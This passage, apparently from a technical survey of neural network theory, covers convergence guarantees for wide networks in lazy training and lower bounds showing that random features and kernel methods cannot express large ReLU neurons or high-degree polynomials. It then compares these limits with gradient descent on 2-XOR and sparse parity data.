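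The only substantial assumption about the data is that λ0, here for the tangent kernel of both layers, is positive. If the width also meets explicit conditions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists and is unique, and the squared error at time t is at most ‖y‖² exp(−λ0t/2). The Lean proof covers the concentration of the initial Gram matrix, the equation for the predictions, the bound on each neuron's movement and the resulting bound on drift. In the version first submitted for review, the movement bound was still an assumption.

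Zhu evaluated the width conditions for tanh, with δ = 0.01 and ‖y‖² = n, on random inputs from the sphere. Numerical estimates of λ0 over ten draws of the inputs ranged from 0.048 to 0.066 for 16 examples and from 0.054 to 0.086 for 32.

| | 16 examples, d = 8 | 32 examples, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons needed for concentration | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Neurons needed to limit drift | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

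The network must satisfy both conditions, so the stricter one, the drift condition, determines the width. With these settings, it requires about 450,000 n⁴/λ0⁴ neurons.

Writing the proof in Lean also showed that the concentration step used a looser bound than necessary. Bernstein's inequality for matrices requires an upper bound on the variance of the random matrices. The standard choice is the square of the largest norm that one neuron pair's matrix can have, which is 1,024 for 16 examples. In Monte Carlo estimates, the norm of the actual mean square was only 16 to 26. For a Gram matrix error of 0.3, using the actual value lowers the estimated width from about 400,000 neurons to between 7,500 and 11,200, a factor of 36 to 53. For 32 examples, the factor is 94 to 121.

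Zhu has not yet built the sharper estimate into the main theorem, and it would not lower the total width, because drift still requires at least 10¹⁵ neurons. Changing how the proof measures movement could help more. Like Du and colleagues, Zhu bounds the movement of each neuron. The network's second derivative can be of order √m when distance is measured by the largest movement of any neuron, but it is at most of order 1/√m when measured by total distance, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi do. Zhu proved a linearisation bound in total distance in Lean, but the bound still assumes that the error decays.

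### Convergence outside lazy training

A proof that lets the features move doesn't need width to limit their drift, but it can no longer use a fixed kernel to show that the error goes to zero. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) takes this approach for networks built from smooth blocks with residual connections, including a common form of transformer. Inputs and outputs both have d dimensions. The network is wide enough if one block near the output has more than nd hidden neurons, or n per output coordinate, and the other layers can be narrow.

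For almost every initialisation, gradient descent on the squared loss then reaches a region where the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold. The step size must stay below a limit set by the smoothness of the loss near the training path, and it must avoid finitely many exceptional values. The proof also allows an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks before training. Wang shows that the least eigenvalue of the current tangent kernel's Gram matrix is positive at every step, but does not give a lower bound that holds throughout training. The loss therefore keeps falling until the gradient is small, but the eigenvalue may shrink and progress may become very slow.

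Wang proves that, outside a set of weights with zero volume, every point where the gradient is exactly zero is a global minimum. But training can approach a point in that set without ever entering the set, so the gradient can become small while the loss stays large. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the training error reaches zero.

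## Why random features cannot express a single large neuron

The guarantees so far show that a wide network does at least about as well as a good linear predictor on its random initial features. How useful this is depends on which functions such a predictor can represent. In 2019 Yehudai and Shamir proved that it needs either exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients to approximate even a single ReLU neuron, which a network with one hidden neuron represents exactly.

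### The linear case

A milder version of the problem appears with a linear target w*·x, where w* has length 1 and the inputs are d-dimensional standard normal vectors. Suppose the m features are also linear, w₁·x, …, wₘ·x, with random directions drawn from any rotation-invariant distribution. If m is at most d/2, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−cd), for some constant c > 0, every linear combination of the features has a mean squared error of at least ¼.

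For standard normal inputs, the mean square of a·x is ‖a‖², so the smallest possible error is the squared distance from w* to the subspace that the m random directions span. On average this squared distance is 1 − m/d, which is at least ½ here. In high dimensions it varies little between draws, so it rarely falls below ¼. With 500 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the error is about ½, whereas gradient descent on the 1,000 coefficients of an ordinary linear predictor finds w* easily.

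A modest number of random features is enough to express a linear neuron, because d random directions almost surely span the whole d-dimensional space. Nonlinear neurons are harder to express because neurons with different weights do not all lie in a d-dimensional space.

### The theorem

The squared norm ‖f‖² is the mean of f(x)² over standard normal inputs x in d dimensions. The features are f₁(Wx), …, fₘ(Wx), where the matrix W has random unit vectors as rows. The functions fᵢ are arbitrary, except that each feature has norm at most exp(c₂d). The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive and universal.

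For every d above c₁, there is a bias b* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 such that the following holds for every weight vector w* of length d³. With probability above 1 − exp(−c₃d) over the draw of W, any coefficients uᵢ that achieve

‖Σᵢ uᵢ fᵢ(Wx) − max(0, w*·x + b*)‖² ≤ 1/50

also satisfy

m · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴).

The proof itself gives a probability of 1 − m exp(−c₃d), which is close to 1 unless m is already exponentially large.

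### A sawtooth made of neurons

The proof first looks at a function that is harder than a single neuron. Let a = 6d² + 1 and

ψ(z) = −1 + max(0, z + a) + 2 Σⱼ (−1)ʲ max(0, z + a − 2j),

where j runs from 1 to a. To the left of −a, ψ equals −1. At −a the first ReLU switches on and the graph rises with slope 1. Two units later a ReLU with coefficient −2 turns the slope to −1, and after another two units a ReLU with coefficient +2 turns it back. Between −a and a, the graph therefore zigzags between −1 and 1 with a period of 4. In ten dimensions it takes 602 ReLUs to build.

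For a vector w of length d, ψ(w·x) is a zigzag wave in the direction of w. Each ReLU in it is a neuron with weight vector w and a bias between −a and a. Since w·x has a standard deviation of d, typical inputs are spread over many teeth of the wave. The teeth extend for 6d standard deviations on each side, so almost no input falls outside them. The mean square of the wave is therefore about 1/3, and a mean square of at least 1/6 is enough for the proof.

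### Why a fixed function misses a random sawtooth

For any fixed function f, the correlation between f(x) and ψ(w·x), meaning the average of their product over all inputs, is almost always tiny when w points in a random direction. The square of this correlation, averaged over w, is at most 20‖f‖² exp(−cd) for some constant c > 0.

Yehudai and Shamir derive this from an earlier lemma of Shamir's that uses Fourier analysis. A sawtooth is a sum of sine waves, and for standard normal inputs the average product of two sine waves is

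E[sin(u·x) sin(v·x)] = ½ exp(−‖u − v‖²/2) − ½ exp(−‖u + v‖²/2).

The main wave in ψ(w·x) has a frequency vector of length πd/2, or about 16 in ten dimensions. The average product of two such waves is about 10⁻⁵⁴ when the angle between them is 60 degrees, and still below 10⁻⁶ at 20 degrees. Two sawtooths are therefore almost uncorrelated unless their directions are nearly the same or opposite, and the chance of this for two random directions falls exponentially with d.

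This produces a very large family of nearly uncorrelated functions. If functions of norm 1 are perfectly uncorrelated, their squared correlations with f add up to at most ‖f‖², so f can correlate noticeably with only a few of them.

### From the sawtooth to one neuron

Suppose that m features are all nearly uncorrelated with ψ(w*·x), and let g be a linear combination of them with coefficients ũᵢ. Expanding the square gives

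‖g − ψ‖² ≥ ‖ψ‖² − 2|E[gψ]| ≥ 1/6 − 2m · maxᵢ|ũᵢ| · exp(−c₃d).

The error stays close to 1/6 or above it unless m times the largest coefficient is exponentially large.

The sawtooth is a sum of about 6d² neurons. If the features could approximate each neuron with moderate coefficients, the same sum of the approximations would approximate the sawtooth. The neurons' coefficients in the sum are 1 and ±2, so a root-mean-square error of 1/(50d²) on each neuron would add up to at most about 0.24 for the whole sawtooth. This is a mean squared error of at most about 0.06, which is less than 1/6. At least one neuron must therefore be hard to approximate this well. Multiplying that neuron by d² raises its weight norm from d to d³ and the error from 1/(50d²) to 1/50.

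This calculation rules out a root-mean-square error of 1/50, but the theorem concerns a squared error of 1/50, which is a weaker requirement on the features. The printed proof mistakenly treats the two as the same at this step. The theorem still holds for large d, because a sawtooth with only about d^1.5 teeth covers all but an exponentially small share of the inputs, and using fewer neurons reduces the total error.

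So far, we only know that the neuron is hard to approximate for some direction w*. Standard normal inputs and the random rows of W have the same distributions after any rotation. Rotating the target therefore does not change how well such features approximate it, so every direction is equally hard.

### Arbitrary features and kernels

Features of the form f(Wx) include the neuron features and the outputs of deeper random networks whose first layer applies a random linear map. They generally do not include the gradient features, because xⱼ·1[wᵣ·x ≥ 0] also depends on the coordinate xⱼ.

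A second theorem by Yehudai and Shamir covers any distribution over sets of m functions, as long as no function has a norm above exp(c₂d). The weight norm, the range of biases, the error and the conclusion are the same as in the first theorem. The second theorem applies to gradient features, features from random networks of any architecture, and kernel methods, whose predictors combine one feature K(x, xᵢ) per training example.

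The theorem guarantees only that a neuron with some weight vector w* is hard to express, and which w* may depend on the distribution of features. It cannot cover every w* because it allows arbitrary features, and one of them might be the target neuron itself.

### How demanding the target is

The weights in this theorem are very large. For a neuron with norm d³ and no bias, the mean square of the output is d⁶/2. In ten dimensions that is 500,000, so a squared error of 1/50 is only 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the total. Dividing the neuron and the error by d³ turns this fixed squared error into 1/(50d⁶) for a neuron of norm 1, so the equivalent accuracy requirement becomes stricter as d grows.

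The proof does not identify which bias makes the neuron hard to express, but that bias cannot be extreme. If the bias is very negative, the neuron is off for nearly all inputs, and a predictor that always outputs zero is accurate enough. In ten dimensions, this happens once the neuron's boundary is about five standard deviations from the centre, although the theorem allows distances of up to 60.

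A NeurIPS reviewer of Yehudai and Shamir's paper objected that the theorem does not specify the size of c₁, so it might not apply to dimensions that occur in practice. The reviewer also asked why exponentially large coefficients should prevent learning. In the earlier guarantees, the number of training steps grows with the squared length of the comparator's coefficient vector, so the guarantees would require exponentially many steps for a comparator with such large coefficients. This limits the guarantees but does not prove that training must fail.

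### Why the polynomial results still hold

The same paper proves that wide networks learn polynomials, with a width that is polynomial in d for each fixed degree. This does not contradict the limit on random features, because a low-degree polynomial cannot closely approximate a large ReLU neuron near its kink. For a neuron with norm d³ and no bias, a squared error of 1/50 requires a polynomial of degree about 1.6d⁴, or more than 16,000 in ten dimensions. Since this degree grows with d and appears in the exponent of the width bound, the bound is no longer polynomial in d.

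### Removing the condition on coefficients

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the number of features must be exponential even with arbitrarily large coefficients. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved this for arbitrary features in *Approximate is Good Enough*. Their result covers all ReLU neurons with a weight norm of at most order d³ and a bias of at most order d⁴. If, for each of these neurons, the best linear predictor on m random features has an expected squared error below some fixed number less than ½, then m is at least exponential in d.

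The proof works by counting dimensions and is simplest for parities. Let the input be d random signs. The parity function of a subset of the coordinates is the product of the signs in that subset. The 2ᵈ parities are uncorrelated, and each has mean square 1. All linear combinations of m features lie in a space of at most m dimensions. For any N uncorrelated functions with mean square 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto this space sum to at most m. The average squared error over the N functions is therefore at least 1 − m/N, whatever the coefficients.

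With 20 signs there are 1,048,576 parities, and reaching an average squared error of ½ requires at least 524,288 features. A predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

The argument for neurons uses sawtooths in different directions instead of parities. Kamath and colleagues show that one can choose exponentially many directions for which the sawtooths are almost uncorrelated. When each sawtooth is scaled to norm 1, the matrix of their correlations has a least eigenvalue of at least ½, which is enough for a similar counting argument. Each sawtooth is a sum of about 6d² neurons, so features that approximate every neuron well must also approximate every sawtooth.

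This result again shows only that some neuron is hard to approximate, not that neurons in every direction are. But for features of the form f(Wx), rotating the neuron's weight vector does not change the expected error, so the error depends only on the weight norm and bias. If one neuron is hard, then every neuron with the same norm and bias is also hard, without any condition on the coefficients.

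A kernel method that learns every neuron in this class to the stated accuracy also needs exponentially many training examples, because a standard kernel predictor uses only one function per example. This holds even if the method's designer knows the input distribution and chooses the kernel to suit it.

These results apply to the squared loss, so they do not show that fixed features fail under the classification guarantees of earlier sections. In classification, only the sign of a prediction matters, so a large squared error does not imply many mistakes. Kamath and colleagues show that a comparable lower bound for classification error, for any explicitly described class of functions, would settle a long-standing open problem about the size of two-layer threshold circuits.

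### Neurons of moderate norm

The number of random features needed is no longer exponential in d if the weights are moderate and the accuracy is fixed. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) used ReLUs with random directions and biases to approximate functions whose slope is at most L everywhere, with inputs distributed uniformly over the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. A neuron with weight norm L is one such function. If its mean output is at most L in absolute value, the number of random ReLUs needed for a root-mean-square error of ε is polynomial in d when L/ε is fixed.

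The polynomial can have a very high degree. Ignoring factors that do not depend on d, the bound is d² times the square of the number of points with integer coordinates in a d-dimensional ball of radius 2L/ε. For a fixed radius k, that number grows like d to the power k². If L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the radius is 20 and the bound grows like d⁸⁰².

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for the class as a whole. Hsu and colleagues prove that the function

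f(x) = 4√2 ε sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ))

requires at least a quarter as many random ReLUs as there are ways to choose ℓ of the d coordinates, whatever the coefficients. For ℓ = 5 and d = 100 this is about 19 million, and L/ε is about 40. Once L/ε reaches the order of √d, the requirement becomes exponential in d.

These lower bounds are for sine waves, so they do not determine the norm at which a single neuron becomes hard to express with random features. The paper only sketches similar results for Gaussian inputs.

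### Gradient descent on one neuron

Yehudai and Shamir contrast their theorem with proofs that gradient methods easily learn a single neuron. Without a bias, it is simple to see why. Suppose that the inputs are standard normal, the target is max(0, v·x), the trained neuron is max(0, w·x), and the loss is half the mean squared error. If θ is the angle between w and v, the negative gradient is

((π − θ)/(2π)) v + (‖v‖ sin θ/(2π‖w‖) − ½) w.

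The second term only changes the length of w, and the first always pulls w towards v. Gradient flow therefore turns w towards v from any starting direction except the one exactly opposite v. The formula does not contain d. A weight norm of d³ lengthens training only by an amount of order log d, because the error shrinks exponentially.

The hard neurons in the negative theorem have a bias, but the proofs that Yehudai and Shamir cite for gradient descent usually leave it out. They said in a footnote that they did not expect this to be a real obstacle, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) found in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* that a bias makes the problem considerably harder.

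When the inputs are uniform on a ball around the origin and the neuron has no bias, gradient flow reaches the target with probability 1 over a standard random start. With a bias, it can fail about half the time. If every weight, including the bias, starts at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1 and the ball has a small radius ρ, gradient descent never leaves its starting point with probability above ½ − ρ√d, where d is the input dimension. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, this lower bound is 40%. The bias starts out negative about half the time, and it then usually outweighs w·x for every input in the ball, so the neuron is off everywhere and its gradient is zero.

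Starting the bias at zero does not always help. Vardi and colleagues construct a target with a large negative bias that is active only in a thin cap at the edge of the ball. For about half of all random starts, no input activates both the target and the trained neuron. The gradient then does not depend on the target's direction, and gradient flow never reaches the target. The failure hardly matters in this example, because the target is almost always zero and the remaining loss is exponentially small in d. But if half of the inputs lie in a similar cap, the remaining loss can be arbitrarily large for a large enough ball.

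They also found every point where training can stop, assuming that the inputs are bounded and their density stays above a positive constant on the region they occupy. Apart from the origin, where the loss has a kink, these points are the target and all weights for which the neuron is off on every input. The weights that keep the neuron off fill a cone of positive volume on which the loss is flat. Normally distributed inputs are unbounded, so the gradient at some of these points is nonzero, but it is exponentially small.

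With further assumptions about the inputs and the starting point, Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a target neuron with a bias, and that the error shrinks geometrically. Under mild assumptions, a random start succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(d)). The negative theorem does not identify which bias makes the neuron hard for random features, so we cannot directly check whether these guarantees cover the same neuron.

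### A hard neuron without a bias

The contrast does not depend on the bias, because the dimension count also works for large neurons without one. For example, the target d³ max(0, w·x), with ‖w‖ = 1 and d even, can be expanded in polynomials of w·x that are uncorrelated for normal inputs. If the directions of two such neurons differ by an angle θ, their degree-d parts, scaled to norm 1, have correlation (cos θ)ᵈ. In high dimensions this correlation is tiny for almost every pair of directions, so a small set of features can capture the degree-d parts for only a few directions.

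In 100 dimensions, any set of 10²⁰ fixed features leaves a squared error of more than 900,000, averaged over all directions w, even if the coefficients can be arbitrarily large. That is only about two millionths of the neuron's mean square, but far above 1/50. Gradient flow on a single neuron learns the same target from almost every starting point.

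## How the number of features grows with a polynomial's degree

Counting dimensions also shows that the number of random features needed to fit polynomials of low degree is a specific power of d. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) establishes what m random features can fit and what a kernel method can learn from n examples. The inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √d, so each coordinate has mean square 1. The hidden weight vectors are random unit vectors, and the loss is the squared error.

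On this sphere, every function with a finite mean square is a sum of parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The degree-k part is a polynomial of degree k that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. In 100 dimensions, for example, x₁³ splits into the linear part 2.94x₁ and the degree-3 part x₁³ − 2.94x₁. The linear part accounts for about 61% of the mean square, so a linear predictor does fairly well on x₁³. A "pure cubic" is a target with only a degree-3 part, so no linear predictor does better on it than predicting zero everywhere.

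The possible degree-k parts form a space of dimension B(d, k), which is close to dᵏ/k! when d is much larger than k. For d = 100, B(d, k) is 100 for degree 1, 5,049 for degree 2 and 171,600 for degree 3.

### A staircase of degrees

When m lies between successive powers dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹ and is not too close to either, the best linear predictor on the neuron features, given unlimited data, fits the target's parts up to degree k and misses the higher-degree parts. Its error is the mean square of the missed parts, apart from a fraction of the target's mean square that vanishes as d grows. With gradient features, the same number of neurons fits one degree more, up to k + 1. Plotted against log m/log d, the error stays flat between whole numbers and drops near each of them.

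The result holds for each target function separately, whereas most earlier lower bounds concerned the worst function in a class. It requires an activation with a nonzero component of every degree the features are meant to fit. The plain ReLU without biases has no components of odd degree above 1, so neither of its feature families can fit a pure cubic at any width. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used the shifted version max(0, z − 0.5) in their simulations, while Yang and Li supplied the missing degrees with extra features.

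### Why the dimension sets the limit

The dimension count and the rotational symmetry used in the previous section together give the lower bound for a target g that has only a degree-k part and mean square 1. Rotating g in every possible way covers the degree-k space evenly, so the share of g that m features capture, averaged over all rotations, is at most m/B(d, k). By symmetry, the expected error is the same for every rotation, so for every such g it is at least

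1 − m/B(d, k),

however large the coefficients are. For gradient features, md replaces m, because each neuron has d trainable weights.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove the full staircase by studying the correlations between the neurons' degree-k parts. For d = 100, the degree-3 parts of two random neurons have a root-mean-square correlation of 1/√171,600, or about 0.0024. When m is well below dᵏ, the matrix of these correlations is close to the identity, so the degree-k parts are nearly perpendicular, and there are far too few of them to span the space they lie in.

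For lower degrees, there are many more features than dimensions, and suitable output weights can combine them into any polynomial of that degree. Each neuron also adds unwanted higher-degree parts, but these are nearly uncorrelated and average out over many neurons. Fitting a degree-k part with m neurons leaves an error of order dᵏ/m. A width somewhat above dᵏ is therefore enough for these inputs, compared with the d^(12k²) in Yehudai and Shamir's guarantee.

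### A cubic in 100 dimensions

The symmetry argument gives the smallest number of neurons that could fit every polynomial part of a given degree when d = 100:

| Degree | Dimension of the space | Neurons, neuron features | Neurons, gradient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 5,049 | 51 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 171,600 | 1,716 |

With 10,000 neuron features, the expected error on a pure cubic is at least 94% of its mean square. The same bound holds for gradient features with 100 neurons, which also have 10,000 trainable weights, so the two families are equally powerful per trainable weight here. Gradient features need less computation per trainable weight, though, because computing the m inner products wᵣ·x takes about md multiplications in either case, and gradient features have d times as many trainable weights for the same m.

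In simulations with d between 20 and 100, neuron features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, the sum of the first half of the squared coordinates minus the sum of the second half. Gradient features, tested for d = 30 and d = 50, learned this quadratic but did no better than a constant on the cubic Σᵢ (xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). An ordinary network needs only about d neurons to approximate either target. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this for the cubic by pointing every neuron along a coordinate axis and fitting the output weights, which gave a much lower error. They chose those directions knowing the target, so the experiment shows that a good small network exists but not whether gradient descent would find it.

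### The same limit for training examples

A kernel is rotation-invariant if rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. On the sphere, such a kernel depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, so each term K(x, xᵢ) in a kernel predictor is a neuron feature whose weight vector is a training input. The lower bound for neuron features therefore also applies to these predictors, with n in place of m. If n is smaller than dᵏ⁺¹ by a factor of a small power of d, no rotation-invariant kernel can learn anything beyond degree k.

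The tangent kernel of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth if the initial weights are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance within each layer. Adding layers therefore does not remove the barrier for infinitely wide networks in lazy training. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, such a network can capture on average at most 6% of a pure cubic.

Kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a multiple of the squared kernel norm, reaches this limit once n is well above dᵏ log d. The multiple can be so small that the predictor fits noisy labels almost exactly. Fitting the noise does little harm because the kernel's parts above degree k act like an additional penalty. They nearly vanish between different training inputs and add roughly the same constant to every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix, as the penalty does.

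Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when m and n are both finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) proves this for neuron features. Once the width exceeds n by a factor of any small power of n, the network matches the infinite-width kernel, so widening it further brings no significant gain. The theorem also covers random-sign inputs and more general distributions whose leading kernel eigenfunctions do not take extreme values on a few inputs.

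The barrier's effect depends on how much of the target lies above it. For a single ReLU neuron with weight norm 1 and no bias, the parts up to degree 2 make up about 98% of the mean square in high dimensions. The degree-3 part is zero, so a kernel method's error stays at about 2% as the number of examples grows from roughly d² to roughly d⁴. The exponential lower bound in the previous section concerns neurons with far larger weights.

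### Quadratic targets and full training

The staircase describes fixed features only. A companion paper, *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019), adds a fully trained network to the comparison. The inputs are standard normal, the activation is quadratic, and the target is xᵀBx plus a constant that makes its mean zero, for a symmetric matrix B. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the dimension, with ρ = m/d. Let ‖B‖² be the sum of the squared entries of B, and define

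τ = (sum of B's diagonal entries)²/(d‖B‖²).

As a share of the target's mean square, the errors in high dimensions are:

- 1 − τρ/(1 + ρ) for neuron features;
- (1 − ρ)² + τρ(1 − ρ) for gradient features if ρ is below 1, and zero otherwise;
- the share of ‖B‖² that comes from all but the m largest eigenvalues for full training.

The number τ is the share of the target that is a multiple of ‖x‖². That part would be constant on the sphere, but it varies for normally distributed inputs. It is the only part of the quadratic that neuron features can fit at this width, so their error never falls below 1 − τ, however large ρ is.

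Gradient features represent every quadratic form except on the directions perpendicular to all the initial weight vectors. If m is below d, there are d − m such directions, and they depend on the random weights but not on B. A trained network can turn its neurons towards the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues and fit those first. If B's only nonzero eigenvalue is positive, a single trained neuron fits the target exactly, while gradient features with d/2 neurons still have an error of about 25%.

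For the simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues set d = 450 and used a diagonal B with random entries from an exponential distribution, for which τ is about ½. The formulas then give these errors:

| Neurons | Neuron features | Gradient features | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 450 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The measured errors matched the predictions closely. Training the networks took 200,000 steps with 100 fresh examples each.

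The theorem for full training requires that B have no negative eigenvalues and that all output weights stay fixed at 1. It covers stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step, in the limit of small steps and long training, but gives no bound on the number of steps. The proof shows that every local minimum of the loss is global, because at any other point where the gradient vanishes, the loss curves downwards in some direction.

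For quadratics, the advantage over gradient features disappears at m = d, and every guarantee for lazy training requires a much larger width. Results on quadratics therefore cannot show that very wide networks benefit from moving their features. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the advantage to persist above m = d for polynomials of higher degree, which gradient features cannot fit with a number of neurons proportional to d.

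### High dimension and rotation invariance

The staircase appears only when d is large and the degree is fixed. For d = 10, the spaces of degree 1 to 4 have dimensions 10, 54, 210 and 660. Each degree requires only three to five times as many features as the last, so the error does not stay flat over a long range of widths.

Without rotation invariance, the dimension count still shows that a small set of features misses most polynomials of degree k, but it does not rule out fitting a particular one. A designer who knows that the target depends on only ten of the 100 coordinates can use a kernel on those ten, which has a far smaller space to cover. In the quadratic example with 4,500 neurons, drawing the hidden weights with a covariance proportional to B lowers the error of neuron features from 0.55 to about 0.05. This also requires knowing the target in advance; the next section covers algorithms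 that find the relevant directions from the data. Tangent kernels of convolutional networks are not rotation-invariant either, so the theorem does not apply to them.

Like the lower bounds for a single neuron, these results concern the squared error and do not generally extend to classification. But they are consistent with the d² examples that tangent-kernel classifiers need for noisy 2-XOR data, where the label is a degree-2 polynomial.

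### Effective dimension

Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, asked why kernel methods do nearly as well as networks on some image datasets, despite the barrier. In their model, the target depends only on d₀ signal directions, where d₀ is much smaller than d. The inputs have variance r² in each signal direction and variance 1 in each of the others. For kernel methods and both feature families, the effective dimension

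d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

then replaces d in the staircase.

Up to a factor of two, d_eff is the total variance of the inputs divided by the variance in one signal direction. For inputs rescaled to length 1, a signal coordinate has a mean square of about 1/d_eff, and a degree-k product of such coordinates has a mean square of order 1/d_effᵏ. A stronger signal lowers d_eff, which makes these products larger in the kernel's feature space, so the kernel needs fewer examples to learn them.

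In the paper's simulations, d is 1,024 and d₀ is 16. Ignoring constants, a kernel method needs this many examples for the degree-2 part:

| Variance r² in signal directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,000 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

At r² = 64, the kernel method does as well as it would with only the 16 signal coordinates as input, but the barrier still applies within those 16 dimensions.

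By contrast, a network can align all its neurons with the signal directions, so the smallest error achievable at a given width does not depend on r. The network's guaranteed advantage over gradient features shrinks as r grows and ends when d/r² falls to d₀. This theorem concerns the best possible network, not a trained one. In the simulations, trained networks had much lower errors than both feature families and were less sensitive to r. Their test error still rose somewhat as the signal weakened, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain why.

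Gradient features no longer match neuron features in this model. Each neuron still has d trainable weights, but only about d_eff of them help, so neuron features achieve a lower error with the same number of weights.

A small effective dimension helps only if the target lies mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, studied polynomial kernels on normal inputs whose variance in the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−α). For α between 0 and 1, the effective dimension is of order d^(1−α). If the target's coefficients fall quickly enough from the leading directions to the later ones, about d^(k(1−α)) examples are enough to start learning its degree-k part. If they fall slowly, the threshold stays at dᵏ. For d = 10,000, α = ½ and degree 2, these thresholds are 10⁴ and 10⁸ examples. For α above 1, the effective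 dimension does not grow with d.

Image data seem to have the favourable alignment, since low spatial frequencies carry most of the variation between images and most of the information about the label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. On the original images, a two-layer network, both feature families, their kernels and even a quadratic polynomial had similar accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which spread the variance over more directions. The accuracy of the random features and kernels fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less.

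In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the low frequencies with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that the label depended only on the weaker high frequencies. Tangent kernels again lost accuracy much faster than networks, on Fashion-MNIST and, with a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. These gaps appeared only after the researchers altered the images.

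## Functions that gradient descent learns and fixed features do not

The limits on fixed features show a weakness of lazy training only if gradient descent does better on the same targets. It does better when the target is a single neuron without a bias. Richer targets are harder to analyse because the hidden weights have to move far and the Gram matrix no longer stays fixed. Most proofs change the data, the width or the training algorithm to avoid this difficulty, so they differ in how much they show about ordinary training.

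### 2-XOR data and a regularised network

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, compared the two approaches on noisy 2-XOR data, where two of the d coordinates determine the label and the rest are random signs. Four neurons are enough for these data, because

σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂) = |x₁| − |x₂|

equals the label on every input. The network in the theorem has at least four neurons and minimises the logistic loss plus a very small multiple of its squared weights. Its minimiser has close to the largest possible margin for weights of its size, and it misclassifies a share of new examples of order √(d/n) at most. For any fixed error rate, a number of examples proportional to d is therefore enough.

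A tangent-kernel predictor trained on at most d² examples misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs, regardless of its coefficients. The kernel averages over infinitely many random neurons, most of which respond mainly to the noise coordinates, and putting most of the weight on the few useful neurons would require a very large kernel norm. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the network requires 1,000 examples and the kernel requires a million. This limit applies directly to classification error, unlike most of those in the last two sections.

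However, the guarantee for the network applies to the global minimum of the regularised loss. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches this minimum in polynomially many steps, but their proof covers only infinitely wide networks and requires, among other conditions, a form of differentiability that the ReLU lacks.

### Sparse parities

In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) analysed gradient descent on a network of finite width. The label is the product of k chosen coordinates out of d, where k is odd and every coordinate is ±1. If all the coordinates are independent random signs, no single coordinate correlates with the label, and gradient descent gets almost no information about which coordinates matter. Daniely and Malach therefore made the signs independent in only half of the examples. In the other half, the k relevant coordinates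 share one random sign, which equals the label because k is odd. Each relevant coordinate then has a correlation of ½ with the label, and the others have none.

Fixed features fail on the independent half. Take any N features with values between −1 and 1, and output weights of length at most B. At zero weights the hinge loss is 1, and its gradient consists of the N correlations between the features and the label, with a minus sign. Since parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations of one feature with all of them add up to at most 1. If k is at most d/16, there are at least 16ᵏ subsets of size k, and the average squared length of the gradient over these subsets is at most N/16ᵏ. By convexity, no allowed choice of weights can lower the loss by more than B times the gradient's length. For some subset, the loss over all the data is therefore at least

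½ − B√N/(2·4ᵏ).

With a million features, B = 1,000 and k = 15, this bound is 0.4995. Daniely and Malach's argument is longer and gives a weaker bound, with 2ᵏ√2 in place of 2·4ᵏ, but it also shows that N or B must be exponential in k.

The first training step identifies the relevant coordinates. The proof treats the hinge loss as positive on every example at the start, so the gradient for a hidden weight is proportional to the correlation between its coordinate and the label, taken over the inputs for which the neuron is on. For many neurons, this correlation is large on the k relevant coordinates and close to zero on the rest. The first step also includes weight decay, set to cancel the weights' initial values exactly. At least a fraction of order 1/√k of the neurons then compute approximately σ(τS + b), where S is the sum of the relevant coordinates and τ varies between neurons. The parity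 depends only on S, which has k + 1 possible values, so a weighted sum of such neurons can represent it.

After one large step adapts the features to the data, the remaining steps are small and the hidden weights stay near their new values. Training is lazy again, so the regret argument from Daniely's 2017 theorem applies.

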